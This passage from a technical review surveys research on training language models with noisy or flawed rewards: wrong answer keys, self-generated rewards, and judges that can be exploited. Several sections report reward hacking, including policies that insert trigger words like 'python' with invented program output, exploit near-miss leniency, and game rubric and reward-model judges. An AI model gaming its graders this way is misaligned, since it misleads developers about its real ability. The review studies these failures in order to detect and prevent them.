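The claim that models can tolerate a moderate share of wrong labels also holds up, though wrong labels do reduce performance. A loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels is hardly "destructive", and many developers would accept it if correcting the labels were expensive. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% wrong labels in a set of about 1,200 problems. With 90% wrong labels, however, the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labeled problem, even though the set still contained about 120 correctly labeled problems.

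In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that wrong labels did more harm. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 800 problems. The wrong labels were answers that the model would almost never produce itself. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.8 to 44.5 with 10% wrong labels, but only to 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%. We can't tell how much of the remaining gain came from learning mathematics, because there was no comparison run that rewarded only the format of the answers.

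### A wrong answer key and a judge that errs afresh

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the answer key has 15. The policy writes eight answers, of which three are 12, two are 15 and three are other numbers. Both answers of 15 get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including the three correct ones, get −0.58. This repeats whenever the question comes up, and 15 becomes more common as training reinforces it.

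A judge that grades against the correct answer, 12, but reverses 30% of its verdicts at random has a Youden's index J of 0.4. On average, its updates make 12 more likely, though some make it less likely. The wrong answer key has a false negative rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 40% on this question, so its J is −0.4. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that training with this key will make the policy worse at the question, however many answers it samples.

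A wrong key does this kind of damage only if the policy sometimes produces the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues call a wrong label *active* if the policy sometimes produces it and *inactive* if it never does. If the key is 9,871 and none of the eight answers match it, the policy learns nothing from the question. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were highly active because the policy had produced them.

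Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did the most damage as labels, which is surprising because they should rarely match a response and so should mostly have no effect. One possible reason is that when only one response in a group matches the label, GRPO gives it the largest possible advantage, +3.87 in a group of 16. Most of the groups that affect training would then teach the policy to make lucky guesses.

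Errors in an answer key can't average out on a single question, but correct labels on other questions can make up for some of them. Yang and colleagues trained a model with half the labels wrong and compared its most common answers with the true ones. Early in training, accuracy rose about equally on questions with correct and wrong labels, because what the model learned from the correct labels carried over to the other questions. Later, accuracy on the questions with wrong labels fell behind.

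This also means that errors can do harm even when each question is repeated only a few times. Zhu and Kang's model saw each question only three times. Its wrong labels came from its own habits, so an error on one question could reinforce similar errors on others. Lv and colleagues randomly chose which questions to reverse, so their errors had no such pattern.

A small judge without an answer key can fall anywhere between these cases. If it accepts the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, it acts much like a wrong key for that answer, although it may accept the correct answer too. If it accepts the wrong answer three times out of ten and the correct one nine times out of ten, the errors on that question can average out. A developer can check this before training by having the judge grade the same answers several times, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the judge repeats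 the same error.

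## Why some models tolerate bad labels and others do not

The same share of wrong labels can leave one model almost unharmed and keep another from learning. Rahman and colleagues compared six models under three kinds of weak supervision: wrong labels, very few examples, and rewards that the model generates itself. They concluded that a model's tolerance depends mostly on what it learned before reinforcement learning began.

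### Wrong labels in three subjects

The six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Four belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, including two Qwen2.5-Math models with an extra trillion tokens of mathematical pretraining. The other two were Llama models tuned to follow instructions, because the untuned versions didn't reliably give answers in the required format. The questions covered mathematics, science and computer-generated graph puzzles, which are rare in typical pretraining data. For each model, the researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly in some but not all of 16 attempts.

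For each corrupted label, a checking program graded 96 answers sampled from the model, and the most common wrong answer replaced the correct one. These labels are active in Yang and colleagues' sense, because the model already produces them. GRPO training on 2,048 questions ran for 496 steps, so each wrong label was used about 15 times. Each batch had only one update, so clipping, a possible cause of the gains from random rewards, had no effect.

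With up to 30% of labels corrupted, most combinations of model and subject scored close to their results with clean labels. On math and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% corrupted, while Llama did worse once 50% were corrupted. Qwen also did worse on the graph puzzles from 50%, so its tolerance depends on the subject.

More corruption generally meant a lower reward throughout training. Llama's reward on math, however, followed nearly the same curve at every corruption level, which means it learned to give the wrong answers almost as easily as the correct ones.

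Rahman and colleagues present these results as curves, so "close" is a judgment by eye. They also didn't compare Qwen's gain at 70% with the gain from a format-only reward.

### Were the corrupted labels really wrong?

Math and science labels counted as wrong if Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical answers, gave them no reward. The appendix describes no further check. If 16.4% of the "wrong" labels were actually correct, as Zhu and Kang found in a similar dataset, a nominal rate of 70% wrong labels would really be about 59%.

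The true figure could be higher or lower. Rahman and colleagues dropped every question on which the program never accepted the model's answer, which removes some faulty answer keys. But a model may usually write the correct answer in a form the program accepts and sometimes in a form it rejects. If the rejected form is the most common "wrong" answer, it becomes the corrupted label, even though it is correct.

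This could also bias the comparison between models, because each model supplied its own wrong labels. A model that is better at math makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of its rejected answers may be correct ones that the program failed to recognize. Qwen's labels may therefore have contained fewer real errors than Llama's at the same nominal error rate. The 70% figure is best treated as an upper limit on the share of wrong labels that Qwen tolerated. However, the difference between the models also appeared when all the labels were correct, so this experiment isn't the only evidence for it.

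### Reading the saturation step

In that experiment, the models trained on only eight questions. Rahman and colleagues define the *saturation step* as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. For example, if the reward peaks at 0.98, the saturation step is the first step at which it reaches about 0.97.

On math, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302 after gaining 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama3.2-3B saturated at step 55 after gaining 10.8. Qwen gained at most 1.5 more points afterward, and Llama gained none. Before saturating, Llama improved about twice as fast per step as Qwen. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture as the math model but lacks its extra pretraining, saturated at step 170.

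A quickly rising reward can be a bad sign because the model may be memorizing the eight answers rather than getting better at solving problems. Memorizing is quick but doesn't help with any other question. Once the model answers all eight questions correctly every time, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. A model that improves more slowly keeps producing a mixture of right and wrong answers, so it has more time to learn methods that work on other questions.

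Memorization would also explain Llama's low tolerance of wrong labels. Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the share of wrong labels below which, early in training, correct answers keep gaining on the wrong ones. Under simplifying assumptions, the limit is

k × C / (k × C + W)

where C and W are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labeled questions, and k measures how much learning from a correctly labeled question helps with the others. If C and W are equal, the limit is 50% when k is 1 but only 20% when k is 0.25. Memorizing an answer helps with no other question, so a model that mostly memorizes should have a low k.

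*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, points out that a run can level off because it has succeeded and the model has learned what the task could teach, so saturation alone does not indicate failure. A developer can calculate the saturation step only after the run ends, because it depends on the highest reward of the whole run.

Comparing the training reward with results on new questions is more useful than looking at the level of the reward, which is a poor guide to later accuracy. In *CircuitLens* (2026), which compared ways of choosing training questions, the correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18, and the questions with the lowest reward produced the best score on GSM8K. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) plots progress in training reward against progress on new questions, and in a healthy run the two level off together. Rahman and colleagues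 advise that more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help if the reward has leveled off and test scores are flat.

### Varied answers and faithful reasoning

One possible reason for early saturation is that a model tries too few approaches. Rahman and colleagues tested this by sampling 16 answers to each of eight questions and having GPT-4o decide which answers used the same strategy. They then calculated

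diversity = (eᴴ − 1) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of strategies and H is the Shannon entropy of their shares, which is highest when the model uses all of them equally often. Llama's answers to the math training questions were more diverse than Qwen's, even though Llama generalized worse.

This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because the score measures how evenly a model uses its strategies, not how many it has. Sixteen answers score 1 whether they are split equally between two strategies or each use a different one.

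*Reasoning faithfulness* is whether the written steps support the final answer. OpenAI's o3 gave each response 1 if the steps led to the answer, 0.5 if they had serious gaps, and 0 if they didn't support it. A wrong answer could still score 1 if it followed from the reasoning. On math, Llama's correct answers were faithful far less often than Qwen's, as one would expect if Llama had memorized them.

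Faithfulness alone didn't distinguish the models in the other subjects. Nearly all of them scored high on science, and Llama scored about as well as Qwen2.5-Math on the graph puzzles. Diversity among the faithful answers was the only measure on which the best model ranked highest in all three subjects. That makes sense because a model with several sound methods has more to build on, but the test was small, with only three subjects and a few models.

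The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues compared o3 with two other judges on 16 responses and found agreement of 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also checked a few scores by hand and found fair agreement. All 16 responses came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the comparison doesn't show how well o3 judged Llama's reasoning.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose the simpler explanation that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they can already do. They measured this ability by how often at least one of several attempts was correct. Besides math, they tested "Operation" puzzles, on which Llama scored 60.4% before training. The table gives the score changes in points.

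| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B on Operation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +30.2 | +6.1 | +15.6 |
| Incorrect | +16.2 | −6.1 | +9.6 |
| Random | +16.7 | −5.7 | +8.8 |
| Format only | +14.5 | −1.0 | +8.4 |

Llama got worse at math but better at the puzzles when trained with incorrect rewards. There was no sign that the puzzles had leaked into its pretraining data, so memorized test questions can't explain the improvement. But in both cases where incorrect rewards helped, they beat the format reward by less than two points, so much of the apparent tolerance may come from learning to present answers the model could already work out. Being good at a task doesn't always protect a model from bad labels, since Llama started at 86.4% on another set of puzzles and lost 3.2 points with incorrect rewards.

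### Rewards from the model itself

A developer without a verifier can also reward a model using its own outputs. With *majority voting*, the model answers a question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. With *self-certainty*, the reward is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens.

Rahman and colleagues tried both self-certainty and majority voting on 1,024 questions. Self-certainty eventually ruined every model. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering "0" to unrelated questions, and because all its answers agreed, each earned the full reward. In one case, it correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still gave 0 as its final answer.

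He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why this happens. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Rewarding that answer pulls p toward

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.4 and β is 1, the new value is 0.64. Applying the formula again gives 0.83 and then 0.93. A real training step moves p only part of the way to the new value, but p still approaches 1 as long as the same answer stays the most common, whether or not that answer is correct.

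He et al. tested five such rewards, and all produced early gains followed by decline. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty led to repetition. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also found that rewards based on certainty helped with programming early on but risked reinforcing wrong solutions later.

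In experiments by He et al., training on 512 or more questions caused collapse, but training on 32 or 128 didn't. They think that a model can overfit a few questions without changing much elsewhere. In one test, the model improved on other problems even though nearly all the majority answers to its 32 training questions were wrong.

The time to collapse may also help developers choose a model. He et al. trained seven models with majority voting and recorded when the accuracy of the rewards fell below 1%. Models that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training with correct labels. This test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training and needed no correct labels.

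Majority voting initially pushes even Llama-3.2-3B in the right direction. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) calculated the updates that five models would receive from majority votes and from correct labels. For all five, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, within measurement error. Wrong votes on different questions pushed the model in unrelated directions and mostly canceled out across a large batch, while correct votes pushed it in a consistent direction.

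Errors that followed a common pattern didn't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely an update matched the correct direction, on a scale where 1 means identical. With 20% of the labels reversed at random, the match stayed at about 1. Reversing the same share based on answer length lowered it to 0.29.

These results don't rule out a later collapse. The researchers trained only one model, Qwen3-4B, and analyzed only its first 20 steps. Even in those steps, the errors added up slightly faster than chance would predict, and the model trained on correct labels performed better in the end.

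### Preparing a model before reinforcement learning

If earlier training explains the difference, improving it should make Llama more tolerant of bad labels. Rahman and colleagues tested this on the untuned version of Llama3.2-3B. They pretrained one copy further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned each copy in two separate runs on the same 43,500 math problems, teaching it to write out its reasoning before the solution in one run and to give only the solution in the other.

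All four versions then went through reinforcement learning with each kind of weak supervision. The standard instruction-tuned Llama served as a comparison.

| Preparation | Eight examples | Majority voting | 70% corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction tuning | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Solutions only | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Reasoning and solutions | modest gain | modest gain | no clear gain |
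| Math pretraining, then solutions only | no clear gain | no clear gain | modest gain |
| Math pretraining, then reasoning and solutions | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on written reasoning is necessary and that further pretraining strengthens its effect. This conclusion fits the first two columns better than the third, where 70% of the labels were corrupted. In that column, the math pretraining helped a little on its own, but the reasoning examples didn't help without it. A developer worried mainly about wrong labels might therefore prioritize the math pretraining.

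The reasoning examples also made Llama's answers more faithful and delayed saturation, as predicted. But the preparation changed other things, including the model's mathematical knowledge and the length of its answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that preparation matters, but weaker evidence that it matters because it makes answers more faithful.

Earlier work had found that a model's training before reinforcement learning matters even when the rewards are correct. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen improved steadily, but Llama often gave its answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Further pretraining on good mathematical text fixed much of this, and a longer run on over 200 billion tokens made Llama perform as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

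The quality of the text used for further pretraining mattered a lot, and one popular math collection barely helped. The benefits often didn't show up in standard tests until after reinforcement learning, so a developer who tests the model only before reinforcement learning could wrongly conclude that the further pretraining had failed.

Preparation still requires accurate labels. Rahman and colleagues used 43,500 reasoning examples, all with correct final answers, which is about 21 times the number of questions in their experiments with wrong labels. In a field without answer keys, a developer would need some other source of reliable worked examples.

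## Errors a model can learn to exploit

The injected errors described so far were either random or tied to particular questions. Egashira and colleagues took a perfect verifier, added errors tied to features of the answer, such as a format or a phrase, and compared these with random errors. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid errors that depend on such features.

### A perfect verifier with deliberate flaws

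The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, got about 20% of the answers right at the start and about 90% after 500 training steps with the perfect verifier. At each step, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 questions. No question came up twice, so the policy couldn't memorize answers and could only exploit flaws that applied to many questions.

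In separate runs, the verifier had one of these flaws:

- It accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers at random, or rejected 20% or 50% of correct ones.
- It rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas or, in another version, those that lacked it.
- It rejected correct answers written in English.
- It accepted near misses, meaning wrong answers within 10% (or, in a looser version, 100%) of the true value.
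- It accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, such as "Certainly" or "python".

After training, each policy answered 500 new questions 16 times each. The table shows the share of correct answers for most of the flaws.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
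| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
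| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a format, the policy first stopped using it and then learned normally. When the verifier rejected answers in English, it initially rejected nearly every correct answer, but even this only delayed learning for longer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to produce repetitive English words that the language detector misclassified.

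Random errors may have done more than delay learning in some of the OLMo runs. With half of the correct answers rejected at random, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run, and 500 steps are too few to show whether it would have caught up.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. Wrongly rewarding near misses or "Certainly" led to a plateau, and wrongly rewarding "python" led to a collapse. At least for Qwen, the plateaus may also overstate how much training improved its arithmetic. Qwen already scored 53.3% before training when it sampled its words less randomly, so some of its rise to between 64% and 69% may come from less random sampling.

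The same patterns appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. They also appeared with two other training algorithms, except in one run that declined slightly after its plateau.

### How the training signal disappears

With near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Youden's index J, which is 1 minus the false negative rate minus the false positive rate, shows how this affects training. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and, at the start, 10% of the wrong ones, J starts at 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9. As the policy learns to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the false positive rate rises, and J falls to 0 when that rate reaches 1.

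The effect on groups of four answers is easy to calculate if 60% of the policy's answers are correct and all questions are equally hard:

| False positive rate | J | Groups in which all four verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 85% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

The policy learns nothing from such groups, so its accuracy stays about where it was when it learned to exploit the error reliably, while its training reward is close to perfect.

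Systematic false negatives move J in the opposite direction. With the ban on English, J started near 0 and rose as the policy found ways around the ban. The verifier becomes more accurate on the policy's answers as the policy learns to avoid a false negative, but becomes useless if the policy learns to trigger a false positive.

J doesn't explain the collapse, though. The verifier with the "python" flaw still accepted every correct answer, so J could never fall below zero. Under the theory of Rad and colleagues, training would then at worst have stalled, but the theory doesn't cover verdicts that depend on whether a particular word appears.

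### Why one word did more damage than another

The chosen word could also change the rest of the answer. The "Certainly" policy opened with the word and then solved the problem properly. The "python" policy wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one invented output was about −33.05, while the correct answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to answers containing a trigger. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest of their group and negative if they tend to be worse.

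Take the earlier group of eight answers, in which a perfect verifier gives the two correct ones an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Suppose "Certainly" appears in both correct answers and two wrong ones. Its conditional advantage is

(1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 4 ≈ +0.58

If "python" appears in two wrong answers and nowhere else, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

In this group, a verifier that accepts the word "Certainly" makes as many mistakes as one that accepts "Python". Each accepts four of the eight answers, with a false positive rate of 33% and a J of 0.67. As the accepted word spreads, "Certainly" brings sound solutions with it, so the policy keeps much of its skill, whereas "Python" brings invented results that replace sound solutions.

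How often the trigger appears at the start matters too. To study this, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's initial answers, and trained one policy per phrase with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
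| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even when they were rare, because they became more common as the policy learned to solve the problems. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear if they were rare, since most of the reward went to correct answers that didn't contain them, but common ones could take over before the policy had learned much arithmetic. In the run with the phrase "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions and never gave an answer.

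Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, but that product doesn't fit these four runs. The two runs with positive products had middling results, the run with a slightly negative product had almost no harm, and the run with a more negative product collapsed. Conditional advantage and initial frequency are better treated as separate warnings.

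Both depend on the policy as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it. Near misses, on the other hand, made it collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers. A developer would have to measure the conditional advantage again for each new policy, which requires true answers for a sample of questions. (The researchers used 576.)

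A trigger also has to work reliably for the policy to learn to exploit it. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the flaw at all. This makes sense, because a correct answer always earned 1 and the trigger earned only 0.5 on average. Once the policy's average reward rises above 0.5, using the trigger has a negative advantage.

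### Mistakes that work on every question

It is still unclear why "python" almost entirely displaced correct arithmetic when the verifier gave both the full reward. If training raised the probability of every accepted answer in the same proportion, a policy that started with 20% correct answers and 5% wrong answers containing "python" would end up with 20/25, or 80%, correct answers.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a likely reason why a model learns a trick that works on every question more readily than a particular wrong number that the verifier accepts on only one. All questions share the model's weights, so every success on any question reinforces the trick, while the wrong number becomes less likely whenever the model gives it on another question and the verifier rejects it.

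In one experiment, a tiny model learned to multiply single digits, with 64 possible questions. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer, so the false positive rate never changed. The researchers varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When every question had a different wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training and accuracy reached only 84.0%. This difference disappeared when the model had separate parameters for each question.

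The size of the effect is uncertain. With one shared wrong answer, the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong at the end of training ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs, and the learning rate determined whether such answers became more or less common than before training. But sharing a wrong answer made the results worse at every learning rate that kept training stable. This effect could explain why weak unit tests did so little damage in the coding experiments, since a wrong program that passes the tests for one task fails those for most others. Developers can also use the effect to choose which flaws to repair first. When Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, the resulting accuracies differed by up to 38 points.

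### Fewer errors but a worse policy

When the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer, training plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the true answer or only below it. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo, and training could collapse instead of plateauing.

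A one-sided flaw in the verifier may push the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the true answer is 100, and the policy's calculations tend to come out a little too high or too low. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the safest number to aim for is 100, so the flawed reward is still highest for policies that aim for the correct answer. If it accepts only 100 to 110, a policy that aims for 100 loses the reward whenever it comes out slightly low. The safest target is then about 105, even though the true answer is still 100.

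A developer who compared the two verifiers on a fixed set of answers would choose the one-sided verifier, which is the worse one, because at the start it has a smaller share of mistakes and a higher J. Neither measure shows how the mistakes will affect training.

### Using the true verifier now and then

If an accurate verifier exists but costs too much to use at every training step, a developer can use it occasionally. Researchers tried this by replacing the flawed verifier with the accurate one at every 10th or every 2nd step.

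For flaws that had caused a plateau, using the true verifier at every 10th step was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" flaw, this only slowed the collapse slightly, because nine steps of bad feedback outweighed one step of good feedback. Using the true verifier at every 2nd step prevented the collapse, but a developer would then have to pay for half of the expensive checks.

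Even where the remedy worked, the policy usually kept the trick and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so its advantages were zero and the policy learned only from the steps with the true verifier. In a run of 500 steps with the true verifier at every 10th, that leaves 50 useful steps. The remedy should therefore be compared with a short run that uses only the true verifier, which might do nearly as well and would avoid the risk of a collapse. The remedy also doesn't help developers who have no accurate verifier, who are the ones who most need a judge.

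### Judges in mathematics

These flaws were artificial, and the arithmetic task was simple. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied the verifiers that developers use for mathematics. Programs that compare an answer with the answer key almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average, for example because the answer was in degrees and the key in radians. The problem got worse with stronger models and more varied questions.

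To recover these answers, the researchers had a 1.5-billion-parameter judge review whatever the program rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy then averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone, and longer training didn't close the gap. So systematic false negatives can limit how well a policy performs as well as delay its learning. In the arithmetic task, the policy could always switch to a format that the verifier accepted, but switching doesn't help if the program can't recognize the answer in any form the policy tries.

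The researchers next fine-tuned the judge on examples of good grading. On the difficult answers that the program had rejected, the share of the judge's acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. The fine-tuned judge nevertheless worked worse in training. After about 450 steps, its reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell steeply. On science questions, the two diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's best score was 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% it had before training.

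Huang and colleagues also found that trivial text that doesn't attempt a solution can get many judges to approve it, including some much larger ones. A judge that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was much harder to fool. In a training run with such a judge, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o throughout, though this was only one run. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives the policy's text more opportunity to influence the verdict.

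Before fine-tuning, the judge also accepted a lot of trivial text, yet the policy never exploited it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) explains this by multiplying how often the policy produces a kind of text by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one kind 90% of the time, but the policy produces it only once in 1,000 answers. The judge wrongly accepts another kind 60% of the time, and the policy produces it once in 50 answers. In a batch of 256 answers, the first kind would be rewarded about 0.2 times on average and the second about 3 times, so the policy should learn to exploit the second kind first.

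They tested the idea with seven real judges. Their policy almost never produced such text on its own, so they added it to the fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind of text that became common first had the highest product. Using the judge's false acceptance rate alone would have identified the right kind in only 6 of those 12. They also trained the same starting policies against the two judges from the earlier puzzle. On hard questions, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

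Exploitation happened only on hard questions, where fakes that the judge accepts get the largest advantages. The researchers planted the text, so the experiment shows which flaw a policy would find first but doesn't measure how often an ordinary policy would find any.

### Judges that check many requirements

Outside mathematics, judges often grade an answer against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and asked three stronger models whether the answers met them. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, this share stayed between 15% and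 28% and didn't rise.

The judge made ordinary mistakes: it gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, read in a claim that the answer never made, or accepted the right topic in place of the right point. These mistakes became more frequent during training, but their mix hardly changed. The policy could apparently earn credit by writing answers that touched on every listed requirement, without finding a special phrase that fooled the judge. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

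A longer list of rules can make a judge more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each judge checked the rules both one at a time and all at once. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found that the response broke it, but when it checked all 57 rules together, it found no violation.

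The researchers call a judge inconsistent on a conversation when its verdict on the whole set of rules conflicts with its verdicts on the individual rules. With two rules, judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the judge. With all 57 rules, they were inconsistent on 40% to 80%.

Part of that increase may come from the number of checks. If each separate check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 57 checks would produce at least one in 44% of conversations. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also changed their verdicts on individual rules. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always toward leniency. The study measures consistency, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the stricter verdicts were right.

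If the stricter verdicts are right, this leniency produces systematic false positives, and judges may miss more violations when they give a single mark for a whole rubric than when they give a separate verdict on each criterion. Liao and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of their judges, so it is an open question whether a policy would learn to exploit the leniency.

Having judges go through the rules one by one before giving an overall verdict made three of the six more consistent and two less consistent. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to agree with its own separate verdicts reduced the share of conversations where it was inconsistent from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state which ones take priority also helped. With the two best rewrites, 18% and 21% of conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4% went from consistent to inconsistent.

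## Small judges trained to imitate a larger one

A developer who doesn't trust a small judge can train it on the verdicts of a larger one. The large model grades a fixed collection of answers once, and the small model then grades answers during reinforcement learning, which can require millions of verdicts. Researchers can also use the large model as the reference evaluator.

### Quality that rises and then falls

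Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design with models of the GPT-3 generation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters as the reference evaluator and picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices and used each one as the judge for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The reference evaluator's score at first rose with the judge's, but then fell while the judge's score kept rising.

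One formula fitted the reference evaluator's score in the reinforcement learning runs:

R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the improvement over the starting policy, and d is how far training has moved the policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α sets how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows.

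Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different weaknesses in the judge. A judge's scores contain some noise even on familiar kinds of answers, so training partly selects lucky answers instead of good ones, which lowers α. The other constant, β, mostly reflects answers unlike any in the judge's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in the training pairs, the judge may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

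According to the formula, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79. In the experiments, α was nearly the same for judges of every size, while β shrank as the judge grew. A larger judge therefore lets the policy move further and improve more before its quality declines, but the formula predicts a decline for any β above zero.

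The stronger policy didn't exploit the weak judge sooner. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the judge's score and the reference score was about the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it halted the policy sooner on the same curve but didn't improve its quality at any given distance.

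*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the same formula describes DPO and similar methods.

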